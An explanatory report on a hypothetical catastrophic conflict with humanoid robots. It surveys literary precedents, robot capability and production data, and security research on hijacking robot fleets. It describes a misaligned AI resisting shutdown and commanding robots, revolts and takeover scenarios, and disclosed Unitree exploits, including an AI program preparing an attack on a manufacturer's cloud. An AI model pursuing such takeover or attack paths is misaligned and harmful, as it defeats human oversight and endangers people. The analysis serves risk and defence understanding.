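# Catastrophic conflict between humans and humanoid robots

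## What the scenario is and where it comes from

A catastrophic conflict between humans and humanoid robots is a hypothetical event in which human-shaped robots take part in violence so large that a society could not easily recover from it. No such conflict has happened. Novelists and playwrights had worked out most variants of the scenario before anyone could build a robot that walked, and some AI and security researchers now treat a few of them as practical questions. People who argue about the scenario often disagree about whether it could happen and, less visibly, about what it is. A stolen fleet of warehouse robots, an AI system that its developers can no longer control, and robot infantry under a general's orders are problems with different causes. Whether a remedy such as a security patch, an arms treaty, a better grasp of human psychology or a philosophical analysis of technology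 could help depends on which of these problems it has to solve.

### The machines and the terms

A humanoid robot is a robot with a roughly human body plan: a trunk, two arms and usually two legs. According to the British magazine New Humanist (2015), the practical case for this shape is that people have made their surroundings to suit their own bodies. Stairs suit two legs, doors are sized for a person, and handles and switches fit a hand. The same is true of tools and vehicles. A power drill has a grip and a trigger for one finger, and a forklift has a seat, pedals and a steering wheel. A company that buys a humanoid can therefore, in principle, leave its building and equipment as they are. On a flat factory floor, however, a wheeled base with a single arm may well be cheaper. Humanoids are still few compared with the millions of ordinary industrial robots.

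The human shape also matters in a conflict, because rifles, valves and truck cabs are designed for human bodies. A lifelike face matters very little. Gustav Hoegen, who builds animatronic heads for films, told New Humanist that a robot nobody could tell from a person was decades away, but a robot does not need a realistic face to open doors made for people.

A humanoid robot's usefulness depends on the software that moves it. Traditionally, engineers programmed industrial robots separately for each job. A robot foundation model is a large AI model that turns camera images and plain-language instructions into movements for many tasks, so an owner can tell the robot to clear a table without specifying each grasp. It is narrower than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI with broadly human abilities across intellectual tasks and does not require a body. Discussions of robot war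 combine the two because an AGI could plan an attack and robot foundation models could control the robots that carry it out.

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The term implies neither hatred nor consciousness. A program that passes a test by cheating is misaligned in a small way. The larger worry is a misaligned system so capable that people cannot easily correct it. Catastrophe here means millions of deaths or the lasting loss of a society's power to govern itself. This working definition is somewhat arbitrary, as any would be, but it distinguishes the fall of a state from a fatal accident on an assembly line, or even a massacre in one town.

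### Who fights whom

The phrase "war with the robots" covers at least four situations.

In a hijacking, people use stolen robots against other people. The attackers take control from the rightful operators through the robots' software or communications. The robots need no aims of their own, and a perfectly obedient robot suits an attacker best because it will carry out any command that arrives over the right channel. The scenario does assume that the robots can carry out tasks with some autonomy, which affects how many an attacker can control. If every robot needs a person at the controls, ten attackers can run about ten robots, but if the robots can turn a general instruction into movements by themselves, one attacker could direct thousands.

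A misaligned AI could also command the robots in place of a human attacker. The robots would not have to be any more intelligent than they are under human command. All the demanding assumptions are about the AI. It does not have to resent anyone, but it must keep to a goal over a long period, plan towards it, gain access to machines that belong to others and keep people from switching it off.

Robots or AI systems might also be a party with interests of their own, like a state or a trade union. This version is familiar from films and requires the most of the machines. They must have fairly stable preferences, something to gain or lose, and enough foresight to compare a fight with a settlement. If the party consists of many separate robots, they also need some way to act together. This version overlaps with misalignment, since a misaligned AI that could negotiate would fit both descriptions.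 The two differ in how people can respond. People can try to repair a faulty system, but they can also bargain with a party, and may even owe it something. However, a machine could have bargaining power without the capacity to suffer, which some consider the test of moral standing. Richard Ashcroft, a professor of bioethics, told New Humanist that he would ask of robots what Jeremy Bentham asked of animals, which is whether they can suffer.

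The least exotic possibility is that people use robot forces against other people. The robots would only have to follow orders and fight tolerably well, and remote control might be enough. The causes would be the ordinary ones of war and repression, but robots would change what attackers stand to lose by fighting and who has to agree to fight. Strictly speaking, this would be a conflict between humans, but it belongs in this report because the people under attack would face humanoid machines, and their deaths would count the same whether a person or a machine gave the order.

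One version of the scenario can make another possible. For example, a hijacker or a misaligned AI might take over an army of robots that a government built for its own wars.

### What earlier writers took the cause to be

The older literature is nearly all fiction or speculation, so it is not evidence that such a war is likely. It is still useful because each author had to give the fighting a cause, and the proposed causes have not changed much since.

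Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a satire about a country that has outlawed advanced machinery, reworked articles he had written for a New Zealand newspaper in the 1860s. Its machines are steam engines and watches, none of them humanoid. The chapter "The Book of the Machines" presents a treatise whose imaginary author admits that no existing machine is dangerous but fears how fast machines are changing. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for perhaps twenty million years, and notes that machines have advanced enormously in the last thousand. He is not reassured that machines have little consciousness now, because a mollusc has little either. He would destroy the more advanced machines while people still can, and he doubts that anyone could safely rely on a machine's moral sense.

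Most of the treatise's theory of conflict is in its replies to two objections. The first objection is that machines cannot reproduce. The writer answers that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system, and people may play the bee's role for machines. The second is that machines exist only to serve. He answers that people already depend on machines so completely that humanity would die out within six weeks of losing them all. In this account, people keep improving their servants for profit until the servants gradually become masters, without any machine having to decide to rebel. The only war in the book is between human supporters and opponents of machinery. It lasts for years and kills about half the population, and the opponents win after inventing several new weapons.

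The word "robot" in its modern sense comes from the 1920 Czech play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Capek, 1923, in English). Capek took the name from *robota*, forced labour, and gave it to artificial workers made of living tissue. The engineer who designs them assumes that the best worker is the cheapest one, and he leaves out everything that does not help with the work. A good deal of killing comes before the robots' revolt against their makers, for which the play is usually remembered. Human workers in America smash the robots that have replaced them, and other people arm the robots against those workers. Governments then buy robots as soldiers and use them in many wars. A newspaper in the second act reports that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 civilians in occupied territory, evidently on their commander's orders.

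The robots develop aims of their own only after these events. Dr Gall, the factory's head of physiology, has secretly altered a few hundred of them because Helena, the manager's wife, wanted them to be more like people. One of the altered robots, Radius, tells her that he will not work and wants to be master over people. By then robots outnumber humans by at least a thousand to one and know how to shoot. In their manifesto, they order all robots to kill mankind, preserve the factories and mines, and return to work immediately.

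The besieged managers of Capek's factory disagree about who is to blame. Gall blames the European governments that taught robots to fight. Hallemeier, who trained the robots, blames only the robots. Alquist, the builder, blames himself and his colleagues for destroying mankind for profit and progress. Gall's earlier account of why production continued supports Alquist's view better than his own. He says that the universities have petitioned to limit production because human births are ceasing, but the shareholders refuse, the governments want bigger armies, the manufacturers want more labour, and nobody has the courage to demand a halt. Even after the first news of the revolt, the general manager plans to build factories in every country. They would make robots that speak different languages and hate one another, which he expects to keep humanity safe.

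Capek complained that critics had paid too much attention to the machines. The web guide *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* quotes his reply that he "was much more interested in men than in Robots." New Humanist also interprets the play as being about human workers in the age of the assembly line. On this reading, Radius's ambition triggers the revolt, but the underlying cause is that businesses and armies could not stop ordering more robots.

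Isaac Asimov, the American science fiction writer, wanted to get away from stories in which the creature turns on its maker. His Three Laws of Robotics, which he stated in full in the story "Runaround" (1942), are ranked. A robot may not harm a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. The laws fail in the stories partly because the plots need a problem, but the failures are also instructive. In "Runaround" a man casually orders an expensive robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. Because the order is weak and the designers have strengthened the robot's drive to preserve itself, it circles the pool at the distance where the second and third laws balance, while the men who need the selenium run out of time. One of them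 puts himself in danger so that the first law overrides the other two.

The danger in that story comes from instructions that looked complete but were not, and nobody rebels or wishes anyone ill. This makes Asimov's fiction the closest literary precursor to the misalignment problem. He took the idea further in later stories, where robots infer a duty to protect humanity as a whole, which could justify steering people without their consent.

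Hugo de Garis (1990), in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, raised a more basic objection to the laws. De Garis, who directed projects to build artificial brains in Japan and later in China, expected "artilects" (artificial intellects) to experiment on their own structure and keep the changes that worked. A moral code that humans installed at the start might not survive these changes, and people would not be intelligent enough to predict what each change would do. If materials ran short, an artilect might get rid of humans with as little hesitation as people feel about killing mosquitoes. This mechanism is somewhat dated, since developers now train their systems rather than leaving them to mutate, but the fear that a machine's goals will drift from the intended ones does not depend on it.

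In de Garis's better-known scenario, set out in *The Artilect War*, humans first fight each other over whether to build superior machines, or "artilects", at all. The British cyberneticist Kevin Warwick, by contrast, predicted outright that machines would come to rule people. De Garis's "Cosmists" see building artilects as humanity's destiny, while his "Terrans" see it as a threat to the species and count as enemies even the "Cyborgs", who would add artificial parts to their own brains. As household robots grow cleverer each year, the dispute spreads from specialists to political parties, and then leads to the assassination of company heads and arson at robot factories. The work continues because neither China nor the United States is willing to let the other lead in robot soldiers. The Terrans conclude that they must strike before the artilects exist, since afterwards they would certainly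 lose. The Cosmists anticipate this and arm themselves in advance. The war can therefore begin before the machines have any autonomy, as long as many people believe they will soon have it.

The forecast of billions of deaths is the weakest part of the argument. De Garis drew a curve through the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million) and extended it to the late twenty-first century. Three selected wars are a poor basis for a trend, and the curve would give the same toll for any major war of that period, whatever its cause. He also reported that his lecture audiences split roughly evenly when he asked them whether to build artilects, but people who attend such lectures are not a representative sample of humanity. He expected a handheld object storing a trillion trillion bits, one per atom, by about 2020, but no such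 device exists. The first-strike argument depends on whether two camps in that position would have no better option than to fight, which is a separate question from these numbers.

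## What humanoid robots can do, and whether a war would be fought with them

A war with humanoid robots would take a great many of them, and at the end of 2025 the world had only about 20,000, even on the higher estimates. Nobody keeps an official count. TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia put that year's shipments at about 13,000. Two Chinese companies, AgiBot (5,168) and Unitree (4,200), made more than two thirds of the shipments, and UBTECH, also Chinese, came third with 1,000. Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025* gives the research firm IDC's higher estimate, which is roughly six times its figure for 2024. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, puts production at about 16,000.

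The numbers for 2026 are much larger. Counterpoint Research, another market research firm, counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). Its total for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). For the first half, Smart Analytics Global, a Californian firm, counted 19,100, more than 97% of them from Chinese makers, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). A Chinese industry group claimed more than 40,000 from China alone in the same period, according to 世界新聞網's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量 研究報告：前5強都中企* (2026). The counts probably include different machines, since some robots with a human trunk and arms have wheels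 instead of legs.

Most of these robots do little physical work. According to Counterpoint figures reported by 世界新聞網, entertainment and commercial performances, together with research, education and data collection, accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Guiding visitors and shoppers accounted for about 19%, manufacturing for 13% and warehousing for 5%. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places. IT之家 reported that AgiBot's deployment at the Chimelong theme parks would reach about 1,000 robots by the end of the year.

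Price is not much of an obstacle. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an earlier Epoch AI study of what robots can do, gives prices of $13,500 for Unitree's G1, $20,000 for 1X's Neo and $130,000 for Figure's robot. But in the past a robot's sticker price has been well under half the cost of putting it to work, according to *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* (2026), an Understanding AI newsletter article that draws on interviews with roboticists.

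### Running, carrying and falling over

People who think humanoids are advancing quickly often cite the Beijing half-marathon for humanoids. The winner of the first race, in April 2025, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, and only six robots from nearly 20 teams finished, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Humanoid robot outruns humans at half-marathon in Beijing* (2026). A year later, a robot from the smartphone maker Honor won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to the Associated Press's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon, defeating the human world record*. That is less than a third of the earlier time and almost seven minutes faster than any human has run the distance.

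The winner steered itself. Another Honor robot, under remote control, crossed the line first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, according to the American radio station WYSU (2026). It lost because the organisers multiply the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2 to encourage autonomous navigation (Macao News, *Shenzhen's Honor robot smashes the human world record at the Beijing half-marathon*, 2026). The penalty raised its time to just under 58 minutes.

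Legs and balance have improved a great deal in a year, but a road race is an easy test for a robot. The route is fixed, so a team can map it beforehand and prepare one machine for one morning. Nobody tries to stop the robot, and it doesn't have to pick anything up. Brian Machado, who heads the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is easier than most robot tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything", and the same is true of running.

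Ordinary work exposes weaknesses that may not show in a race. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids in the world, has motors that overheat. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that a year or two ago a G1 could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for five minutes at most, and then had to rest for half an hour or longer. Unitree has improved the design, and operators now get 5 to 15 minutes of work for every 10 minutes of rest. According to Understanding AI, it is unclear whether other makers have the same problem, since Unitree saves money on components.

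When a legged robot fails, it usually falls, because most current models have to keep balancing actively. Even a dead battery can bring one down. Agility Robotics, an American maker, still keeps its working humanoids in enclosures, away from people. Some of its robots had worked for some time before they began to collapse whenever they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps until crouching pulled a cable loose, and standing up pushed the cable back in. Such faults appear only after long use, so an army that bought its robots quickly would discover them in the field.

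The machines that come closest to robot soldiers are no sturdier. Foundation Future Industries, an American start-up, builds its Phantom for military and commercial customers. Sfrijan (2026), relaying a BBC report in *Roboții umanoizi ar putea ajunge pe câmpul de luptă*, reported that the first model had no battery of its own and no protection against water or dust, could not get up after a fall, and had hands that lacked strength and dexterity. In its own specifications for the new second model, Foundation plans for about six hours of battery life. It also promises a payload of about 80 kg, nearly three times that of the first, according to Bug's *Humanoidni roboti već se testiraju u Ukrajini, naoružane verzije moguće do 2027*.

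### Hands and unfamiliar places

Robots have progressed further at walking than at doing useful work. Rivière and Denain rated robots on 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation, judging each task by the machine that did it best, humanoid or not. Companies already use robots commercially, or at least in pilot projects, for four of the tasks: picking warehouse items, carrying people through buildings, delivering food and working under water. Fixed arms, wheeled machines, drones and small submarines do these jobs, and none depends on a humanoid. In laboratories, robots can sort packages, fold laundry and tidy a bedroom reasonably well. For the other seven tasks, which include cleaning a kitchen and plugging in cables inside a computer, robots have serious limits or have done only parts of the job.

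Robots typically take three to ten times as long as a person to do a task. Rivière and Denain consider this a lesser problem, because a slow robot can work for 20 hours a day. They identify the bottleneck as transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining. A company can arrange a warehouse around its robots, but homes and building sites keep changing. Battlefields change too, and the enemy changes them on purpose. Long working hours would also do little to make up for slowness in combat, because a robot that takes half a minute to deal with a door is easy to hit.

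In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published an informal contest of 15 "Humanoid Olympic" tasks, most of them easy for a child, such as opening a door or making a peanut butter sandwich. He expected them to take years to complete. Within months the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* (Understanding AI counts ten). The company's researchers produced training examples by repeatedly steering a robot through each task by hand. Turning a sock inside out took 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data. The trained robot then succeeded 52% of the time and usually took four to ten times as long as a person. In January 2026 Holson published a harder list, which includes hammering a nail. More than seven months later, Understanding AI could find nobody who claimed to have completed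 any of its tasks.

Failure rates depend heavily on the test. According to *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026), Stanford's AI Index found that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, claims that humanoids insert connectors into its battery packs with 99% reliability and at human speed. The two figures are compatible because the factory robots repeat a single job in a place that does not change.

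Human operators often control robots remotely for tasks the robots can't do on their own. When Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a company event in 2024, human operators were evidently controlling them. According to Understanding AI, some of the robots that companies plan to put into homes by the end of 2026 will probably rely on operators too. The need for operators could limit the size of a robot army. If each robot needs its own operator, using robots reduces casualties but hardly reduces the number of people required.

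The software could improve faster than this record suggests. Epoch AI's *Compute for robotic manipulation* found that, as of mid-2025, the largest models for handling objects had used about 1% as much training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training a model) as the largest AI models in other fields. A lack of computing power is unlikely to explain the gap, because many of the strongest robot models come from laboratories that also build the far larger ones. The paper mainly attributes the gap to a shortage of data, although this is based on conversations with experts and public comments rather than a measurement. Language models could learn from text that people had already written, while robot companies have to produce most of their examples themselves. If somebody solves the data problem, the laboratories could apply computing power they already have, and robots might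 become more capable quite suddenly.

General AI models may offer a faster route to capable robots. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How frontier AI models could leapfrog robotics progress* argues that, although new releases have seldom led directly to better robots, a sufficiently capable model might control robots itself or greatly improve the way engineers train them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tested the first possibility. General models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints, but they completed real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. In August 2026 the start-up Generalist announced a robot model that it says can complete a new task after one human demonstration. This claim concerns the weakness that Rivière and Denain consider most important.

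### From 20,000 robots to an army

The US armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty. If the world's fleet of humanoid robots starts at 20,000 at the end of 2025 and doubles every year, it would reach nearly the same size, 1.28 million, at the end of 2031. So far the fleet is ahead of this schedule. Adding Counterpoint's 38,000 gives about 58,000 robots by the end of September 2026. Doubling every year from there, the fleet would reach 1.3 million in early 2031.

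The last doubling is the hardest, because makers would have to deliver 640,000 robots in a single year. Denain and Rivière calculated that the world's current output of precision reducers would support only about 500,000. A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint that reduces speed and increases torque, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them. The limit will probably rise, since Denain and Rivière expect suppliers' present plans to provide enough reducers for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030. However, their estimate assumes fairly simple hands. If most makers copied Optimus, which has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, the number of reducers per robot could triple, which would use up some of the gain.

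Demand for humanoids is harder to predict than the supply of parts. Production has recently doubled about every six months, but Denain and Rivière call this pattern anomalous because it began from a few hundred robots and most buyers want them for research or publicity. Smart Analytics Global expects shipments of 60,000 in 2026 and half a million a year by 2030. If growth between those years is smooth, makers will have shipped a little over 1.1 million humanoids in total by the end of 2030. If a breakthrough lets robots do most manual work and demand surges at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production of 5 to 10 million a year is plausible by the end of 2030.

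Even if all 1.28 million robots were used, far fewer would be active at any given time. If a quarter were waiting for repair and the rest worked for two hours and then charged for two, 960,000 would be in working order and 480,000 would be active at once. (Two hours is also the limit that Rivière and Denain give for the best four-legged robots.) If the work were heavy and the robots needed cooling breaks like the G1's, the number active would drop to between 160,000 and 290,000. A six-hour battery with the same charging time would raise the 480,000 to 720,000, and swapping batteries would help further if someone were there to do it.

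The repair rate and the charging time are guesses, and the comparison is slightly biased against the robots, because soldiers also sleep and fall ill, and a large part of any army consists of clerks, cooks and mechanics. But a robot army would need mechanics too, and for now they would be people. An owner who wanted to fight all of humanity would first have to replace them.

A large state could afford 1.28 million humanoid robots, though neither it nor anyone else would necessarily want to spend the money that way. The robots would cost about $17 billion at the G1's price, or about $166 billion at the price of Figure's robot, not including repairs and other expenses.

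### Why an attacker would choose something else

Humanoids are of little use to someone who wants to kill as many people as possible. A robot on foot has to get near its victims, often a few at a time, and they can run away, lock doors or shoot at it. A missile covers the distance in minutes, and a contagious pathogen copies itself without a factory. Of the objections to the idea of a war with humanoid robots, this is the hardest to answer, because the engineering that improves humanoids will also improve other weapons.

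Production figures support the view that a war would rely more on drones than on humanoids. Manufacturers built about 1,000 drones for every humanoid in 2025, or 16 million drones in all by Denain and Rivière's estimate. Drones are also easier to make quickly. In response to the war in Ukraine, production of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, rose to more than 2 million a year, starting in small workshops without purpose-built factories. A new humanoid factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

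Sankaet Pathak, the chief executive of Foundation Future Industries, argued in an interview for Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026) that an AI trying to destroy humanity would not send 100,000 humanoids when it could use drones or nuclear weapons (reported by Investor.bg in *Подготвят задвижвани с AI хуманоидни роботи за бойното поле*). He is more worried about people misusing widely available AI models for cyberattacks and disinformation. He thinks humanoids make sense only where a mission calls for precision, so that soldiers can reach their objective without wrecking buildings or hurting civilians.

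Pathak sells humanoids, including to armies, so he benefits if people find them useful and unthreatening. The production figures independently support his comparison with drones, but his claim about precision is weaker. Robots that complete simple hand tasks about half the time are not yet precise, and a human shape does not give a robot the judgement needed to tell a civilian from a fighter.

On the ground, humanoids also compete with wheeled vehicles. Parakilas (2026), in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*, notes that wheeled vehicles have held decisive advantages in cost, endurance and survivability in Ukraine. This is partly because wheeled robots run for 10 to 20 hours on a charge, by Rivière and Denain's figures. A wheeled vehicle that loses power also stays upright with its load on board, while a humanoid falls over. Wheeled vehicles can also be low and flat,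 which presumably makes them harder to hit than a robot the height of a man.

Wheels cope badly with rough or sloping ground and cannot climb stairs. The Ukrainian evidence is therefore strongest for hauling loads across fairly open country and weaker for fighting inside a block of flats. Foundation tested the Phantom in Ukraine for moving supplies and mapping the inside of buildings, but a company's trials of its own product are weak evidence.

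### What the human shape is still good for

The case for drones assumes that the attacker wants to destroy things and can choose any weapon. Many attackers instead want to take something over in working order. A drone can wreck a power station, but an attacker who wants to run it has to get through the doors, hold the control room and operate the equipment. Likewise, a ruler who wants a city's residents to obey needs someone to guard buildings, search homes and make arrests. If a whole society permanently lost its self-government this way, that would be a catastrophe even if few people died.

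The human form gives a robot a modest advantage in getting into buildings. Entry-level four-legged robots cost about $1,600, and factories made about 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025, five times the number of humanoids. Wheeled research robots have opened doors and used lifts. A humanoid is better for jobs that require climbing stairs and having two hands free, and such jobs arise in many buildings.

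The argument that humanoids would be useful in war because they can use human tools works best for an attacker who has to improvise. An army that plans ahead can mount a gun on a vehicle and doesn't need robots with hands. But someone who has just got hold of a thousand humanoids can have them use whatever rifles, trucks and keys are available, if the robots are skilled enough to handle them, which at present they mostly are not.

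Labour is a more serious reason. Capek's robots were ordered to spare the factories and go back to work, and any victor that means to survive without its enemies' labour would also have to keep the factories running. Power lines break and pumps wear out, and bombers cannot repair them. A human ruler with enough robot workers would no longer have to fear a strike, and an AI system with enough of them might eventually do without people, especially if the robots could build more robots. Not all of these workers would have to be humanoid. Rivière and Denain found that the humanoid form is rarely the best one in industry, where a fixed arm or a wheeled machine usually does better. But existing power stations and workshops suit human bodies, and a victor might not have time to rebuild them.

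Humanoids may also end up in people's homes, where no army could easily station its weapons. If families buy them for housework, millions of machines with hands will already be there when a conflict begins. Drones are cheaper, but that would not matter to an attacker who took over robots that families had already bought. For now the danger is small, because so few homes have one. 1X hopes to put its robots into homes by the end of 2026, but it has made them light and yielding to reduce injuries if they fall, and it excludes families with young children from its testing programme.

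### Which versions survive the objection

A competent attacker trying to exterminate humanity would not choose an army of humanoid robots. A misaligned AI with access to drones or pathogens would have the same reasons as a human attacker to prefer those weapons. It might still use humanoids as workers, or for the few tasks that need a humanoid body, but it would fight mostly with other weapons.

Humanoids could still be used in a hijacking, because a hijacker takes whatever robots are already in place. The harm would depend on how many there are. If all of the roughly 58,000 humanoids shipped by September 2026 turned on people, each would have to kill about 17 to cause a million deaths, before its battery ran out or someone knocked it over. With 1.28 million robots, the average would be less than one death per robot. Sabotage could do more harm per robot, but very few humanoids work near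 power stations today.

The choice of weapon matters least if the robots are a party to the conflict with interests of their own. A conflict over how people treat humanoids, or over whether humanoids may refuse to work, would involve them whether or not they make good soldiers. People might strike first, as the workers in Capek's play did. Whether robots could become such a party is far less certain than the shipment figures.

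Humanoid forces under human command remain plausible, but in a more limited role. Cheap vehicles and drones will probably keep their lead on open ground for years. Humanoids are better suited to occupation and repression, which take place among people and inside buildings, often against opponents with few weapons. A government could take a city with drones and wheeled vehicles, then use humanoids to hold it. Holding a city would require far fewer than a million humanoids, but they would have to be considerably better with their hands than those on sale in 2026.

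## Hijacked robots: how one flaw could turn a whole fleet

To hijack thousands of robots at once, an attacker needs to exploit something they share, such as a mistake in the software that a manufacturer installs on every unit, an encryption key that is the same in all of them, or the online service that sends them updates. An attacker who had to break into robots one at a time would never control many, because each would take a separate effort and other owners would switch theirs off after the first few attacks. Safety engineers use the term "common-cause failure" when many machines fail at once because they share a component, update channel or flaw.

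In the scenario that worries security researchers, an attacker breaks into a component that many robots share and orders them all to injure people or wreck equipment at the same time. Recovery is slow because robots had been doing much of the repair work and people are afraid to switch them back on. Researchers have demonstrated the first part of this scenario on real humanoids, but nobody has demonstrated the rest.

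### A thousand robots or a million

Suppose a million humanoids are in use and an attacker has a 0.1% chance of hijacking any one of them in a given year. If the chances are independent, the attacker will hijack 1,000 robots a year on average. The standard deviation is the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 32, so the total would fall between about 940 and 1,060 in 19 years out of 20. A society could plan for such a predictable number of hijackings much as it plans for car theft.

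Now suppose that all the robots take their software from one server, and that the attacker has a 0.1% chance of capturing it each year. The average is still 1,000 robots a year, but in 999 years out of 1,000 the attacker gets none, and in the remaining year the attacker gets a million. The standard deviation rises to about 31,600, a thousand times what it was.

The difference matters because an attack is a catastrophe only if it kills enough people. To kill a million, 1,000 hijacked robots would have to kill 1,000 people each, while a million robots would have to kill one each. Independent break-ins would practically never give an attacker enough robots. With the shared server, the chance that an attacker gets enough is 0.1% a year, or about 2% over 20 years.

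Real fleets lie somewhere between the two cases. If only a hundredth of each robot's risk came from a shared server, the chance of losing the whole fleet would be one in 100,000 each year, and the shared server would still account for nearly all the danger of a catastrophe. Dividing the million robots among ten manufacturers with separate servers would raise the chance of losing some fleet in a given year to about 1%, but the loss would normally be limited to 100,000 robots. This works only if the manufacturers' systems are separate. If all ten buy the same chip or AI model, any flaw in it will be present in every fleet.

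The calculation keeps the chance at 0.1% to isolate the effect of sharing, but in practice the chance would change too. A server that controls a million robots is worth far more effort to an attacker than one robot. But a manufacturer can guard one server better than a million owners can guard their robots, and can repair it for everybody at once.

Shark's robot vacuums provided a real example of a shared channel in 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that a researcher found that a digital certificate from one vacuum could be enough to command others in the same region of Amazon's cloud. He tested this only on two vacuums he had bought. Over 24 hours, he also saw about 674,000 machines in one region send the kind of reply linked to the command feature, though that doesn't prove he could have controlled them all. The manufacturer fixed the flaw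 in its cloud service in July, and owners didn't have to install anything. A hijacked vacuum can film a living room but can't do much other harm.

### What researchers found in a commercial humanoid

Most published findings on humanoids concern Unitree, especially its G1. Unitree shipped about a third of the humanoids that Omdia counted in 2025, so a flaw common to all its models could affect a large part of the world's fleet.

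In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up their robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reported that the flaw affected the G1 and H1 humanoids and two models of robot dog, and gave an attacker complete access. The researchers said an infected robot could find others within Bluetooth range and infect them without human help. As far as IEEE Spectrum knew, this was the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity agency, lists the flaw's severity as 7.3 out of 10, or high, in *CVE-2025-35027*. TechRadar noted in *Calm down everyone* that the spread would depend on how owners configure, update and operate their robots.

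Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, took a G1 apart and examined its software in the same month. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) credits Unitree with an elaborate two-layer encryption system but reports that it relied on fixed keys. Piacente (2026), in *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad*, notes that with fixed keys, what works on one unit can be repeated on others. The G1 was also sending data about its state to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. According to Mayoral-Vilches, the data included sound and images.

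He then ran an AI program on the robot, which mapped the manufacturer's cloud service and prepared an attack on it but did not take over any other robots. This finding bears most directly on fleets because it suggests that one hijacked robot could be a way into the system behind all the others. A robot security company benefits from public concern about such attacks, but Mayoral-Vilches also quotes an earlier survey's statement that no major, publicly documented cyberattack had yet targeted humanoids.

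Unitree announced on 29 September 2025 that it had completed most of the fixes, according to Ammon News' *Unitree humanoid robots send data to China every 5 minutes*. In a statement quoted by PC Gamer, the company said it collects no private or sensitive data without the user's authorisation. Mayoral-Vilches accused Unitree of ignoring earlier disclosures. Makris, who had previously found a backdoor (a hidden way in) in the company's Go1 robot dog, asked whether Unitree was adding such weaknesses on purpose or was just careless.

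John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called the backdoor intentional. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) also reported Unitree's reply that its newer models, including the humanoids, had a more secure version and were unaffected. Less than six months later, Makris and Finisterre published the flaw they had found in those newer models.

Unitree's relations with researchers were better in 2026. In August the security researcher Olivier Laflamme described two ways to gain full control of the G1 EDU, a version of the G1. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), one attack began within Bluetooth range and relied on an error in Unitree's cloud service, which gave customers a robot's key without checking that they owned the robot. Unitree fixed the error in July, before Laflamme published,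 and he says the fix stops the attack as he demonstrated it. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., software released on 1 September reportedly blocks the attack too, though Laflamme has not tested it. Nobody has confirmed whether other Unitree models have the same flaws. Laflamme praised the company's quick response and received $6,700 in rewards.

Unitree is probably not unusual. In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a database of published weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software. Of its 255 records on robots, 167 describe weaknesses that an attacker could use over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group found confirmed fixes for only half of the 255, compared with 90% for AI software. It judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety. These figures cover only weaknesses that somebody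 has looked for and reported, so they don't show what share of working robots an attacker could take over.

### From control to mass violence

Laflamme used two robots in one room to test whether his attack could spread. A Bluetooth infection travels only as far as the radio signal, so it would usually stop at the edge of a building unless somebody carried an infected robot elsewhere. Places with hundreds of identical humanoids are still rare. The theme parks where AgiBot is deploying about 1,000 robots are an exception, but nobody has shown that AgiBot's robots have Unitree's flaws. An attack through a cloud service isn't limited by distance, so errors like the one Unitree corrected in July are more worrying than Bluetooth weaknesses alone.

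Hijacking a robot doesn't make it more skilled. An attacker with full control of a G1 can use its motors, cameras and speakers, but the robot still overheats, falls over and struggles with unfamiliar objects. To make it fight, the attacker would have to train it for violence or rely on a robot foundation model.

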